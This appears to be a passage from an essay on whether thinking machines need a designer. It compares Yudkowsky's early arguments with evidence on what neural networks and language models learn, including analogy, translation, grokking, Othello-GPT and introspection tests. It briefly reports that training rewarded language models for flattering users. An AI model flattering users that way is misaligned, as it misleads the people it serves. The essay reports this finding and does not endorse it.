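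This is a reasonable complaint about how people did research, and Minsky had made a similar one. It is less convincing as an argument that thought needs a designer, because the complexity of a mind is different from the complexity of the process that makes it. Yudkowsky quoted the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who wrote that evolution has no special tendency to build simple and general principles into its designs. That may be true of the designs, but the process that produces them is simple. Copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others. Someone could therefore agree that the mind is a tangle of specialised parts and still look for a simple process that produces it.

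Yudkowsky wrote in his fragment that researchers would never find simple elements and interactions from which human thought would arise without further programming. But evolution had started with something very like that and had no programmer.

### What the word "emergence" explains

Yudkowsky made a different argument against the idea in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He objected to people who call intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" and think they have explained it. Everything larger than a quark arises from the interactions of smaller things, so the label applies to a market crash as well as a mind, and doesn't explain how either works. He thought it was fine to say that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, because quantum electrodynamics is a detailed model of how. He suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", to see whether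 the sentence conveyed any less.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on LessWrong, defends the word "emergent". To call consciousness emergent is to claim that a whole has properties its parts lack, which is more informative than calling it a phenomenon. The word can also exclude some explanations. Prices in a street market emerge from many separate bargains, whereas in a planned economy an official may set them. Saying that a price emerged rules out the explanation that an official set it, though it does not explain why the price is a particular amount.

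Charpentier reasoned that artificial networks were still very simple yet already effective at some tasks, so more complex ones would develop memory, analogy and other thinking abilities. This prediction does badly on part of Yudkowsky's test, because changing "develop" to "magically develop" would leave us knowing no less about the mechanism. It does well on the rest, because people could build larger networks and look for these abilities, which is more than Yudkowsky thought talk of emergence could offer. Charpentier also asked how anyone would program translation from Russian to English, or poetry. Yudkowsky answered his question about analogy but not these two.

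The essay criticizes a bad explanation, but a bad explanation of an event isn't evidence that the event won't happen. People bred better wheat long before they knew about genes, even though many of their theories of heredity were wrong.

### Hillis and the programs he could not explain

The computer designer Danny Hillis had already made a similar complaint to Yudkowsky's in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988). He wrote that it would be convenient if intelligence emerged from randomly connected neurons as snowflakes emerge from water molecules, because people could then build it without understanding it. Unfortunately, the concept of emergence gives builders no guidance. Hillis suspected that it was popular partly because it let people accept that the mind has physical causes while keeping it mysterious.

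Hillis thought builders would need to know some principles of the system that produced thought, but he did not conclude that they must understand thought itself first. He thought a little knowledge might help a lot. His example from physics was the flow of fluids, whose equations nobody could solve except in simple cases. Programmers had instead simulated huge numbers of identical particles that move at one speed along a grid of hexagons and bounce off each other. Real molecules don't move this way, but the simulation conserves energy and the number of particles, and that was enough to produce realistic whirlpools and turbulence. Hillis added that physicists who knew a lot about fluids had chosen which features to keep.

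His other example was a simulation he wrote himself, in which programs for sorting numbers competed to survive. Programs that sorted more accurately and efficiently were more likely to leave offspring, which combined the instructions of two parents with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands had evolved very efficient sorting programs, but Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked.

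Ten years before Yudkowsky's post, Hillis's simulation had given a machine a complex ability that nobody wrote or fully understood. The ability was only sorting, which is a long way from abstract thought and which people already knew how to program well. The drawback, Hillis admitted, was that he would have had very little idea how to fix the simulation if it had failed.

Hillis did not expect intelligence itself to emerge in this way. In his parable, apes imitate one another's cries, and the catchiest "songs" spread. Some songs become associated with particular moods or activities, so a clever ape can learn from them that another has found food. Apes with better memories then do better, and the songs grow into human knowledge and ways of thinking. Hillis compared an artificial emergent system to the ape, since people would have to fill it with human knowledge, much as they teach a child.

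Much of the essay estimates how big such a system would have to be. Experiments on memory suggested that people store fewer than 100 bits a second. For somebody who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day until the age of twenty, the total would be

100 × 57,600 seconds × 7,300 days ≈ 42 billion bits

Hillis thought the real figure was probably nearer one billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. His questions suggest that he expected to need the right amount of storage and a good teacher, whereas Yudkowsky thought a designer needed to know how a concept works internally.

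### A brain that learns its own modules

The 2002 paper quoted Cosmides and Tooby and also relied on their view of the mind. Evolutionary psychologists of their school hold that the mind consists largely of specialised programs that evolution built for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. If so, the designer of a mind has many programs to write. Cannell (2015) argued for nearly the opposite in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. On this view, genes supply a general learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learning produces the rest, including language, logic and planning.

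One argument is about the size of the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even if the genome described nothing but the brain, it would have only one bit for roughly every 17,000 connections. Genes therefore cannot specify the connections one by one, as they could in a tiny brain of a thousand neurons. But they could still specify a good deal of structure, because a short rule can lay out the same circuit many times.

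Experiments on rewired brains are stronger evidence. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the feature detectors typical of the visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see, though less well than usual. Ferrets had not evolved to cope with this operation, so the incoming data must have shaped the region. Cannell also cited blind people who navigate by echoes and process them largely in what is usually visual cortex.

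A reader objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in different people, and even in different species. Damage to one region can leave someone permanently unable to recognise faces, and some newborn animals manage complicated behaviour almost at once. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys any software stored on it, learned or not, and that animals with small brains and short lives have less to gain from learning. He called the rewiring evidence decisive, at least for the cortex.

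The experiments do seem hard to reconcile with a cortex whose regions each come with circuits for one fixed job. But they mostly concern the senses, whereas Yudkowsky listed memory, abstract thought and reasoning about oneself. Cannell's own sketch of the brain also includes the hippocampus, which stores experiences, and the basal ganglia, which route information between regions. Evolution supplied both, so a universal learner of this kind starts with some machinery for memory and control, even if it has to learn how to use it.

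### Selection without understanding

Yudkowsky's 1998 sentence offers only two possibilities, that an ability appears spontaneously or that somebody programs it in, which leaves out natural selection. The sentence sounds convincing because it combines the claim that complex abilities must be selected for by some process, since they do not come from luck, with the claim that they arise only if a designer understands them.

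The history of life supports the claim about causes. The best explanation anyone has for eyes or memory is a very long run of small changes that selection kept. The claim only covers complexity that does something, since snowflakes are intricate and nothing selected them. People also have abilities that selection never rewarded, such as playing chess or writing software, because machinery that selection built for other purposes turned out to have further uses. A system trained on one task might likewise gain abilities that its training never scored.

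The same history contradicts the claim about understanding, since human minds exist and no designer understood them first. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this. In December 1998, when someone called the comparison with a baby spurious, Yudkowsky answered that babies do show we can build intelligence, "by doing the same thing as DNA", but not whether transistors would be enough. DNA builds intelligence without a theory of memory. In his later dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a character describes brains as "designed by evolution", a use of "design" that requires no understanding.

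The remaining argument for a designer is that search without one takes too long. "Evolution is slow. Evolution is stupid," Yudkowsky had told Charpentier, and Minsky had set aside the idea of one huge learning search because it might take a billion years. A designer who understands a problem can skip nearly all of that search. This is a good argument, but it shows only that undesigned minds need too much computing power, and the amount available changes. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2002 paper that neural networks and simulated evolution can learn any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". In other words, they succeed where small changes bring small improvements and the computer is fast enough to take all the steps. He did not estimate how much computing power abstract thought would need.

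The resources evolution used may also be a poor guide to what training a network requires. Natural selection was not a search for intelligence, and each animal's life contributes little information to it beyond the number of descendants the animal leaves. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, uses much more information from each example. It calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The junk-mail unit was trained this way on a small scale.

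A method closer to evolution would change the weights at random and keep the change if the score improved. With two weights, the choice of method hardly matters, but in a network with a million weights, testing each one separately would take a million runs. The standard procedure, backpropagation, works backwards from the error and finds the effects of all million weights with about as much computation as a few runs.

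So the comparison with evolution could not settle whether training would be practical. *the world where llms are possible*, a later LessWrong post by an admirer of *Artificial Addition*, says the parable has held up poorly because learning from huge amounts of internet text worked.

### Whether training counts as design

Gradient descent is not an accident in any useful sense. The weights usually start at random values, but the training score determines which changes are kept, and the result is far from anything random values would produce. The process more closely resembles selection, although there is usually only one network instead of a competing population, and the procedure calculates each change instead of relying on chance.

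Training a network also involves design, since engineers work hard on choosing its layout, the examples and the score. The abilities of a trained network could therefore be said to have designers, but not in the sense Yudkowsky meant in 1998. He had asked for a programmer who understands what the brain does and how, and people can train networks without that understanding.

According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training often rewarded language models for flattering their users. The models became sycophantic because training rewarded flattery, though their makers did not want this. "Selection" describes this better than "accident" or "design", and there is no reason to use a different word when the same procedure produces something the makers did want.

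Yudkowsky later used similar language. The book has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted", and he now treats the lack of a designer as a reason to worry about the abilities, rather than a reason why they will not appear. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, on the same website, grants that experts may know a lot about how to grow an AI, but holds that they know very little about what goes on inside one.

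## What networks have learned without anyone designing it

Charpentier challenged Yudkowsky to program analogy, Russian-English translation and poetry, while Yudkowsky insisted that programmers would have to write memory, abstract thought and reflexive reasoning. Large language models now make it possible to check both lists. These are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. They have learned some of the six abilities much more completely than others.

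### Analogy, translation and poetry

Researchers still test analogy with letter puzzles like the ones Copycat solved. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) traces a dispute that began in 2023, when Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 did as well as or better than people on such puzzles. GPT-3 had probably seen many sequences in the ordinary alphabet, so it might have been matching familiar patterns. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Copycat's co-creator Melanie Mitchell tested this by rearranging the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse.

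Long and colleagues gave puzzles of this kind to five newer models. If the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z, then changing *mqa* to *mqt* replaces the last letter with its successor. The model has to work out this rule and apply it to another string. The test had 100 problems for each of six kinds of change. The researchers ran it once with neighbouring letters and once with letters two places apart.

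| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5 per cent on the harder version in an earlier study, so four of the five models beat them. The weaker models did unexpectedly badly on some tasks. On the harder version, Qwen3.8-27B correctly repaired only 3 per cent of the sequences with one wrong letter, and GLM-5.3 only 7 per cent. The study used one scrambled alphabet and only single-step changes, so it is weak evidence about analogy in general. But Copycat's puzzles were just as narrow, and GPT-5.4 solves this kind almost perfectly, though nobody wrote it a procedure for analogy.

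Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. At WMT, a yearly machine translation contest, professionals mark the errors in each system's output and in a human translation of the same text. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compared the results over three years. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation came first in five of six language pairs, including English to Russian. In 2024, it came first in none of the three pairs, and in English to German the two human versions finished sixth and ninth of nineteen. Depending on the language pair, annotators found errors in 19 to 87 per cent of the segments in these human translations. The machines had beaten the translations the contest used, which may not have been the best a person could do.

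The three language pairs in 2024 did not include Russian. For 2025, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranks a specialised translation network first for translation from English to Russian and Google's general-purpose Gemini-2.5-Pro third. Software produced those scores, and such software misses some errors. Kim and colleagues found that none of the eight measures they tested reliably detected a wrong name in the human translation used for comparison.

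*Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (2025) used human judges to test the ten best systems on 465 items written to be difficult. The best systems often produced natural Russian and handled some hard items creatively, but they struggled where a translator has to understand a passage deeply and rephrase it. They also made beginners' mistakes, keeping English word order and misusing verb forms. Charpentier had asked about both directions, and these results cover only translation into Russian. They still show a general model competing with specialised ones, though nobody gave it rules of grammar.

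Language models learn to write poetry from the poems in their training text, and they write it on request in whatever form the user names. That answers Charpentier's question about how a machine could write poetry. The quality of the poems is a matter of taste, so an accuracy score can't measure it.

### Memory and abstract rules

Minsky had complained that networks lacked a short-term memory. Today's language models are transformers, a type of network in which components called attention heads provide one. Each head compares the current position in the text with earlier positions and copies information forward from those that match. Engineers designed this mechanism, but each head learns what to match during training. Some heads, for example, learn to find the previous occurrence of the current word and retrieve the word that followed it.

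Training also stores facts in the weights, so a model can name the capital of France without looking it up. But the weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model, so it cannot store last week's conversation there. Developers fill this gap with ordinary hand-written programs that save notes and later add the relevant ones to the text the model reads, so Yudkowsky was partly right about memory.

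He did worse on abstract thought, at least in its simpler forms. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers gave a model two groups of three words that followed a rule, such as "cat sun cat" and "lid fog lid", and then the first two words of a third group, "pea jar". The correct third word is "pea", because the third word repeats the first. Under the experiment's other rule, the third word repeats the second. The researchers picked the words at random, so knowing which words usually go together did not help. Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, got 95 per cent right.

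Yang and colleagues then worked out how the model did it, and found three stages:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words within a group. They pass on mainly where the matching word stood, and much less about which word it was. In effect they replace "cat sun cat" with "A B A".
2. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of letters and predict that an A comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers look up which word A stands for in the current group, and produce "pea".

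To check this account, the researchers made pairs of prompts in which the same word was A in one and B in the other. When they copied the activity of the relevant heads from one run into the other, the model's answer shifted as expected. They also found that switching off the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while they had to switch off nearly all of the least important ones to get the same result.

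Psychologists had used this task to argue that people must have machinery for handling symbols. The result suggests that they were right about the machinery and that training can produce it. It also supports Smolensky's expectation that a network would only approximate a rule, because the model's A and B retain some information about the particular words they stand for.

### Whether a model can report on its own states

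Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested reflexivity by putting a known "thought" into a language model's network and asking whether the model noticed. Just asking a model what it is thinking does not test reflexivity, because the model can imitate the many descriptions of people's thoughts in its training text.

Lindsey recorded the model's activity when someone asked it to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that stood for dust. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. This ruled out cases in which the model found itself talking about dust and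 inferred that dust was the injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to have noticed one. Injections also did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable".

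Later work makes it look narrower still. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of usable trials at the most favourable layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 14 per cent at any layer. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models can detect that something is odd but cannot identify it, and then guess.

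Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned even whether the models were detecting a change to their inner state specifically. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt, rather than a change to the model's internal activity, pushed it towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after the researchers had told them to distinguish the two cases. This is consistent with the models reacting to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's model because outsiders have no access to its internal activity.

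*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma3-27B cannot detect injections when it has only learned to predict text. At that stage it claims to detect an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there is one. Another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, gained the ability after training on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, but not after training on good answers alone. This training was not meant to teach the model to detect injections. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to keep records of its own reasoning, and detecting an injection falls very far short of that.

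### How one network learned to add

A network's test scores don't show what training has built inside it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked this out almost completely for one small network. The network had learned to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the answer is 17.

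The task is close to the one in Yudkowsky's parable about addition. The network received each number as a bare label, with nothing to indicate that 51 comes after 50. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It learned to answer nearly all the rest correctly, although the parable's reasoning implies that it would have needed training on those too.

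It managed this by giving the labels parts. The network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. One of its circles wraps the 113 numbers round 14 times, so each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn. The number 50 lands at 70.1 degrees and 80 lands at 328.1 degrees. If w is the size of one step, the network can find the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate ones:

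cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

For 50 and 80 this gives

0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.786

which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees, the position of 17 on the same circle. A similar formula gives the sine, and the two together fix the angle.

The network then has to turn an angle back into a number. It scores every possible answer c by cos w(a+b−c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One circle is not enough for this. Because the numbers wrap round 14 times, 25 lands very close to 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses four more circles, which wrap round 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and 25 gets only

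0.998 − 0.990 + 0.819 + 0.986 − 0.418 = 1.395

Nobody had designed the network to use circles or cosines. Nanda and colleagues discovered that it did by looking for repeating waves in its weights, then checked the finding by removing waves from the network's output. The answers got clearly worse when they removed any of the five waves they had found, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

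Their record of the training shows when memorising gave way to a general method. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

- **Up to epoch 1,400** the network memorised. It soon got every training sum right but failed on most of the others.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400** its results hardly changed. The researchers removed the five waves at each point in training and measured how much worse the network did on sums it already knew. The damage grew steadily, so the network was coming to rely on the waves while its scores stood still.
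- **From 9,400 to 14,000** it discarded the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums shot up to nearly 100 per cent.

The training procedure also shrank all the weights a little at every step, a common technique called weight decay. This favoured the wave method, which needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never got beyond memorising.

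At first this was the kind of network mocked in the parable, but people then worked out how it added. Doing so took a great deal of manual effort on a tiny network with one task, and the answer may not carry over to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later studies in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums.

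### A game board that nobody put in

A board game comes a little closer than addition to what Yudkowsky wanted from a world-model, because the player has to keep track of a changing situation. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network that learned Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network never received the rules or saw a board, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses. Yet more than 99 per cent of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

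It might have done this by learning which moves tend to follow which. To find out, the researchers trained a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe succeeded, but a network can contain information it doesn't use. So the researchers also changed the activity to match a different position. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which means it had been using its internal representation of the board to choose them.

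*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the network records each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The first simple probes read the board badly because they were designed to detect black and white, which made the board seem to be stored in a complicated way. With the new labels a simple probe works, and researchers can change the network's record of a square by adding a fixed pattern to its activity. The network's format is arguably better than black and white because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

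This is good evidence that a network can form a model of something it has never observed directly. Othello is an easy case, though, because the list of moves determines the whole position, whereas text about the real world leaves out most of the situation.

### Whether the abilities appeared suddenly

The addition network seemed to learn its task suddenly, but its internal method had been improving steadily for thousands of epochs. Researchers who study large language models have disagreed about a similar puzzle. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are missing from smaller models and appear in larger ones. In their definition, which *Emergence* (2025) reproduces, a model performs at random until it reaches a certain scale and then does much better than chance. Scale here means the amount of computation, weights and training data.

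Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way people score the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, all-or-nothing scores produce sharp jumps even when the model's underlying predictions improve smoothly. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

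| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a similar pattern in 19 real models. Their scores on a reasoning test stayed close to zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations and then rose sharply. But the smaller models' results predicted how well the larger ones would do on every step except the last, which in one part of the test was a simple division. The most likely explanation is that the smaller models' errors had accumulated by then.

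Smoother scoring does not remove every sudden jump in ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by how well they predict text rather than by size. Even with smoother scoring, some abilities appeared only once prediction error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that combines sudden and gradual change. Its experiments trained models repeatedly on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting point. Some runs produced a sudden jump and others a smooth improvement. A single model may therefore acquire a skill abruptly, while the chance of acquiring it rises gradually with model size. These experiments used small models and partly reset larger ones, since training a large model many times costs too much.

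Much of the dispute doesn't affect Yudkowsky's claim. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use "emergent" both for abilities that appear suddenly and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained. Yudkowsky denied that untrained abilities would appear in anything as complex as thought. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the abilities appeared gradually, but still no programmer designed them. The dispute matters more for Charpentier's prediction that larger networks would do more. Prediction error does fall smoothly as models grow, but nobody in 1998 could have said which abilities would appear as it fell, or when.

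### What people still design

Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly reply that none of these networks learned entirely on its own. Yang and colleagues name two features of the transformer that probably helped their model form variables. Attention compares items by similarity, and it separates what a head matches on from what it retrieves. An engineer who wanted a machine to handle variables might well have chosen both. People also chose the training text and the goal of predicting it. They then wrote example answers, ranked better answers above worse ones, and set problems with answers that a program can check, so the model could practise by trial and error. Even for the addition network, somebody had to decide on weight decay.

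These choices matter a great deal. In the experiments on injected thoughts, one kind of later training produced the ability and another did not. But the choices set only the conditions for learning. The engineers who devised attention knew how it would move information from one word to another, but they did not specify that some heads should turn "cat sun cat" into "A B A".

Yudkowsky's design has held up better in the tools that people attach to a trained model. Long and colleagues report that in 2025 Webb and colleagues got better results on scrambled alphabets by letting a model write and run short programs to do the counting. Developers also connect models to calculators, search engines and stores of notes. Such systems resemble the merger of Kasparov and Deep Blue that Yudkowsky imagined. People write the fast, rigid procedures by hand, as he expected, but a trained network decides when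 to use them.

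## Whether to build in concepts before learning starts

A neural network usually starts training with no concepts. Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to start with a few concepts written by its programmers, so that learning could build on them.

### What the programmers would supply

Suppose programmers want a machine to win the lock game described earlier, in which only red objects open the lock. They could write a procedure that detects when the objects that open the lock have similar colours, which is built-in architecture. They could also write the category "red", which is a preprogrammed concept, or go further and enter the statement that red objects open this lock, which is a built-in fact. People who disagree about how much to build in are often talking about different items on this list.

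Yudkowsky's own rule in the 2002 paper was "Modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented." He thought the second-worst error in AI, after working with bare tokens, was failing to distinguish what programmers can hardwire from what a system must learn. Evolution gave people visual circuits that can form categories, but no knowledge of butterflies. Someone who learns to recognise butterflies also links the category to memories of particular ones and to related ideas such as fluttering, and can imagine a blue one. A programmer who hand-coded a butterfly detector would probably not have the patience to add all that.

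His more detailed example was number. In a simulated world of billiard balls, programmers could write a detector that counts the balls in any group, which would give the AI the concept of "five" almost at once. But the AI could not count groups of balls, or its own thoughts, unless the programmers had anticipated those cases. Each extension would be easy to write, but there would always be another to add. The pairing procedure for "five" described earlier would run more slowly, but the AI could break it down into its steps.

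Yudkowsky called the detector's fault "opacity", meaning that the AI cannot examine the inner workings of a concept somebody else wrote. A neural network is opaque in a different sense, because its makers cannot see what its parts do. He also warned of "isolation", meaning that an AI given a ready-made concept misses whatever it would have had to learn first and the related concepts it would have picked up on the way.

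He therefore preferred teaching. Programmers would set a series of small tasks, each of which the AI could solve only by forming the concept they had in mind. In one format, the AI passes through gates by choosing the right option at each, such as the one with five balls. With two options per gate, the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Even ten correct answers would not prove that the AI had learned "five". If it spends the same time looking at each ball, it might be choosing whatever takes about 20 milliseconds to look at. Psychologists had made a similar mistake with infants who seemed to notice the number of objects in a display but turned out to be noticing the length of the objects' outlines.

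An AI can't play this game unless it already knows what a button is and which button goes with which option. Yudkowsky allowed the programmers to "cheat" here by writing a few concepts as "temporary scaffolding". He said they should build these concepts with the same tools the AI would use to form its own, and that the AI should replace them as early as possible.

He treated built-in facts as evidence. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gives the claim "curiosity leads to discoveries" a 10 per cent chance of being true. It expects its programmers to make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it is true, and once in 10,000 times if it is false. After they make it, the probability is

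(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999

The result depends mainly on how often the AI expects its programmers to be wrong. If it expected them to make a false claim one time in twenty, the same statement would raise the probability only to 67 per cent. Yudkowsky admitted that this was somewhat circular, because the AI's trust in its programmers also comes from them, but the AI can test their reliability against experience. The concepts in such statements could start as skeletons, which experience would fill in.

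### What a head start is worth

Learning theory offers a way to put a price on built-in concepts. Imagine a learner that chooses among a finite set H of possible rules, called hypotheses, and rejects any rule that gets an example wrong. We want the chance that it ends up with a rule whose error rate is above ε to be no more than δ. The standard bound on the number of examples, m, is

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

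where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm. The reasoning behind it is short. A rule with an error rate above ε survives one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad rule survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

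Let ε be 0.05 and δ be 0.01, so that the learner has at least a 99 per cent chance of finding a rule that is right at least 95 per cent of the time. If 100 yes-or-no questions are open about what the rule is, there are 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, and the learner needs

(69.3 + 4.6) / 0.05 ≈ 1,479 examples

If the programmers' concepts settle 80 of those questions in advance, 2²⁰ hypotheses remain and 370 examples are enough. Each settled question reduces the number of examples needed by about 14. This reduction matters a great deal when a robot breaks a cup with every mistake, but hardly at all when a program can generate a million examples overnight.

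Narrowing the set is also dangerous, because the formula applies only if the right rule is still in it. If the programmers answered even one of the 80 questions wrongly, they have thrown out the right rule, and no number of examples will bring it back. The ball-counting detector has this fault because it cannot express the rule "five groups of balls".

Programmers can avoid the gamble by favouring some rules without forbidding the others. A variant of the bound replaces |H| with 1/P, where P is the probability that the learner assigns to the right rule before it sees any examples. For example, the learner could divide half its total probability equally among the 2²⁰ rules that fit the programmers' concepts, and the other half equally among all 2¹⁰⁰ rules.

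| What the programmers do | Examples needed if their concepts are right | Examples needed if their concepts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build in nothing | 1,479 | 1,479 |
| Allow only the rules that fit their concepts | 370 | No number is enough |
| Favour those rules but allow the others | 384 | 1,493 |

Keeping the other rules available requires only 14 more examples. Yudkowsky's way of handling facts also keeps alternatives available, because later evidence can overturn a probability of 99.9 per cent.

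The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but many learners need far fewer. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock was trained on about 3,830 sums. By this formula, that many examples would be enough for only about as many hypotheses as eight 32-bit weights can encode, and the network had thousands of weights. Weight decay still helped it learn the general method, so designers can give a learner useful preferences without building in any concepts.

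### What infants start with

The best-known argument for building in some concepts comes from psychologists who study babies. They show an infant two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measure how long the infant looks at each. Infants look longer when an object seems to vanish or pass through a barrier. Elizabeth Spelke and others explain this by "core knowledge", a set of innate or very early-developing systems for dealing with objects, space, number and other agents. Researchers have found similar expectations in other animals, including chicks.

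Yudkowsky cited Spelke's work on the expectation that objects continue to exist, and thought an AI should have the same expectation by default. In his design, though, it would be part of the senses, which programmers write anyway. Core knowledge of this kind supports his built-in architecture, but not writing concepts like "butterfly" by hand.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) applied the argument to machines. It compared people with a network that had learned to play Atari video games. The network had practised each game for about 924 hours and the human professional for about two, yet on one game, *Frostbite*, the original network did less than a tenth as well as the professional. Lake and colleagues thought that people learn quickly because they bring "start-up software", including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's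 goals. They left open how much of it is innate. Even if infants acquired it in their first months, it could still help later learning.

The gap in practice time has since narrowed without anyone building in those ideas. In 2021, a system called EfficientZero played 26 Atari games after two hours of practice on each. Its median score was slightly above the human reference score, though it did much worse than people on some games. It learned its own model of how each game worked and used that model to plan.

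Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested a network's understanding of physics directly in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Their network, V-JEPA, learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts a learned summary of the hidden part, which can leave out details such as exact pixel values. The researchers showed it pairs of videos that differed in, for example, whether a ball that rolled behind a screen reappeared. They measured the network's "surprise" as the distance between its prediction and its summary of what came next.

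On one set of tests, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs, while untrained copies scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On two other sets it scored only 66 and 62 per cent. A smaller version showed no clear gain over untrained networks on tests of collisions, or of the rule that solid objects don't pass through each other. So the result covers only part of what infants seem to know.

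V-JEPA did better than chance after 128 hours of video and scored well after 1,289. Psychologists have reported that infants of three and a half months expect hidden objects to persist. A baby that age who has been awake nine hours a day has had about 950 hours of watching. Early success in a looking test therefore cannot show that this core knowledge is innate, although the evidence from chicks is harder to explain by practice.

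The comparison between V-JEPA and a baby is limited, since V-JEPA's videos show far more places and activities than a baby sees. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data (2025)* is more doubtful about learning from video alone. The decision not to have V-JEPA predict pixels also mattered a lot, since a rival network that did so performed little better than an untrained one. V-JEPA's designers had built in a good way to learn about objects without building in the concept of an object.

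### Forty years of entering facts

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, who had written Eurisko, began Cyc, the largest attempt to build in facts. The project employed people to write common-sense knowledge in a logical language, for example that people stop buying things once they are dead. Lenat hoped that after about a decade Cyc would have enough knowledge to read ordinary text and learn mostly on its own.

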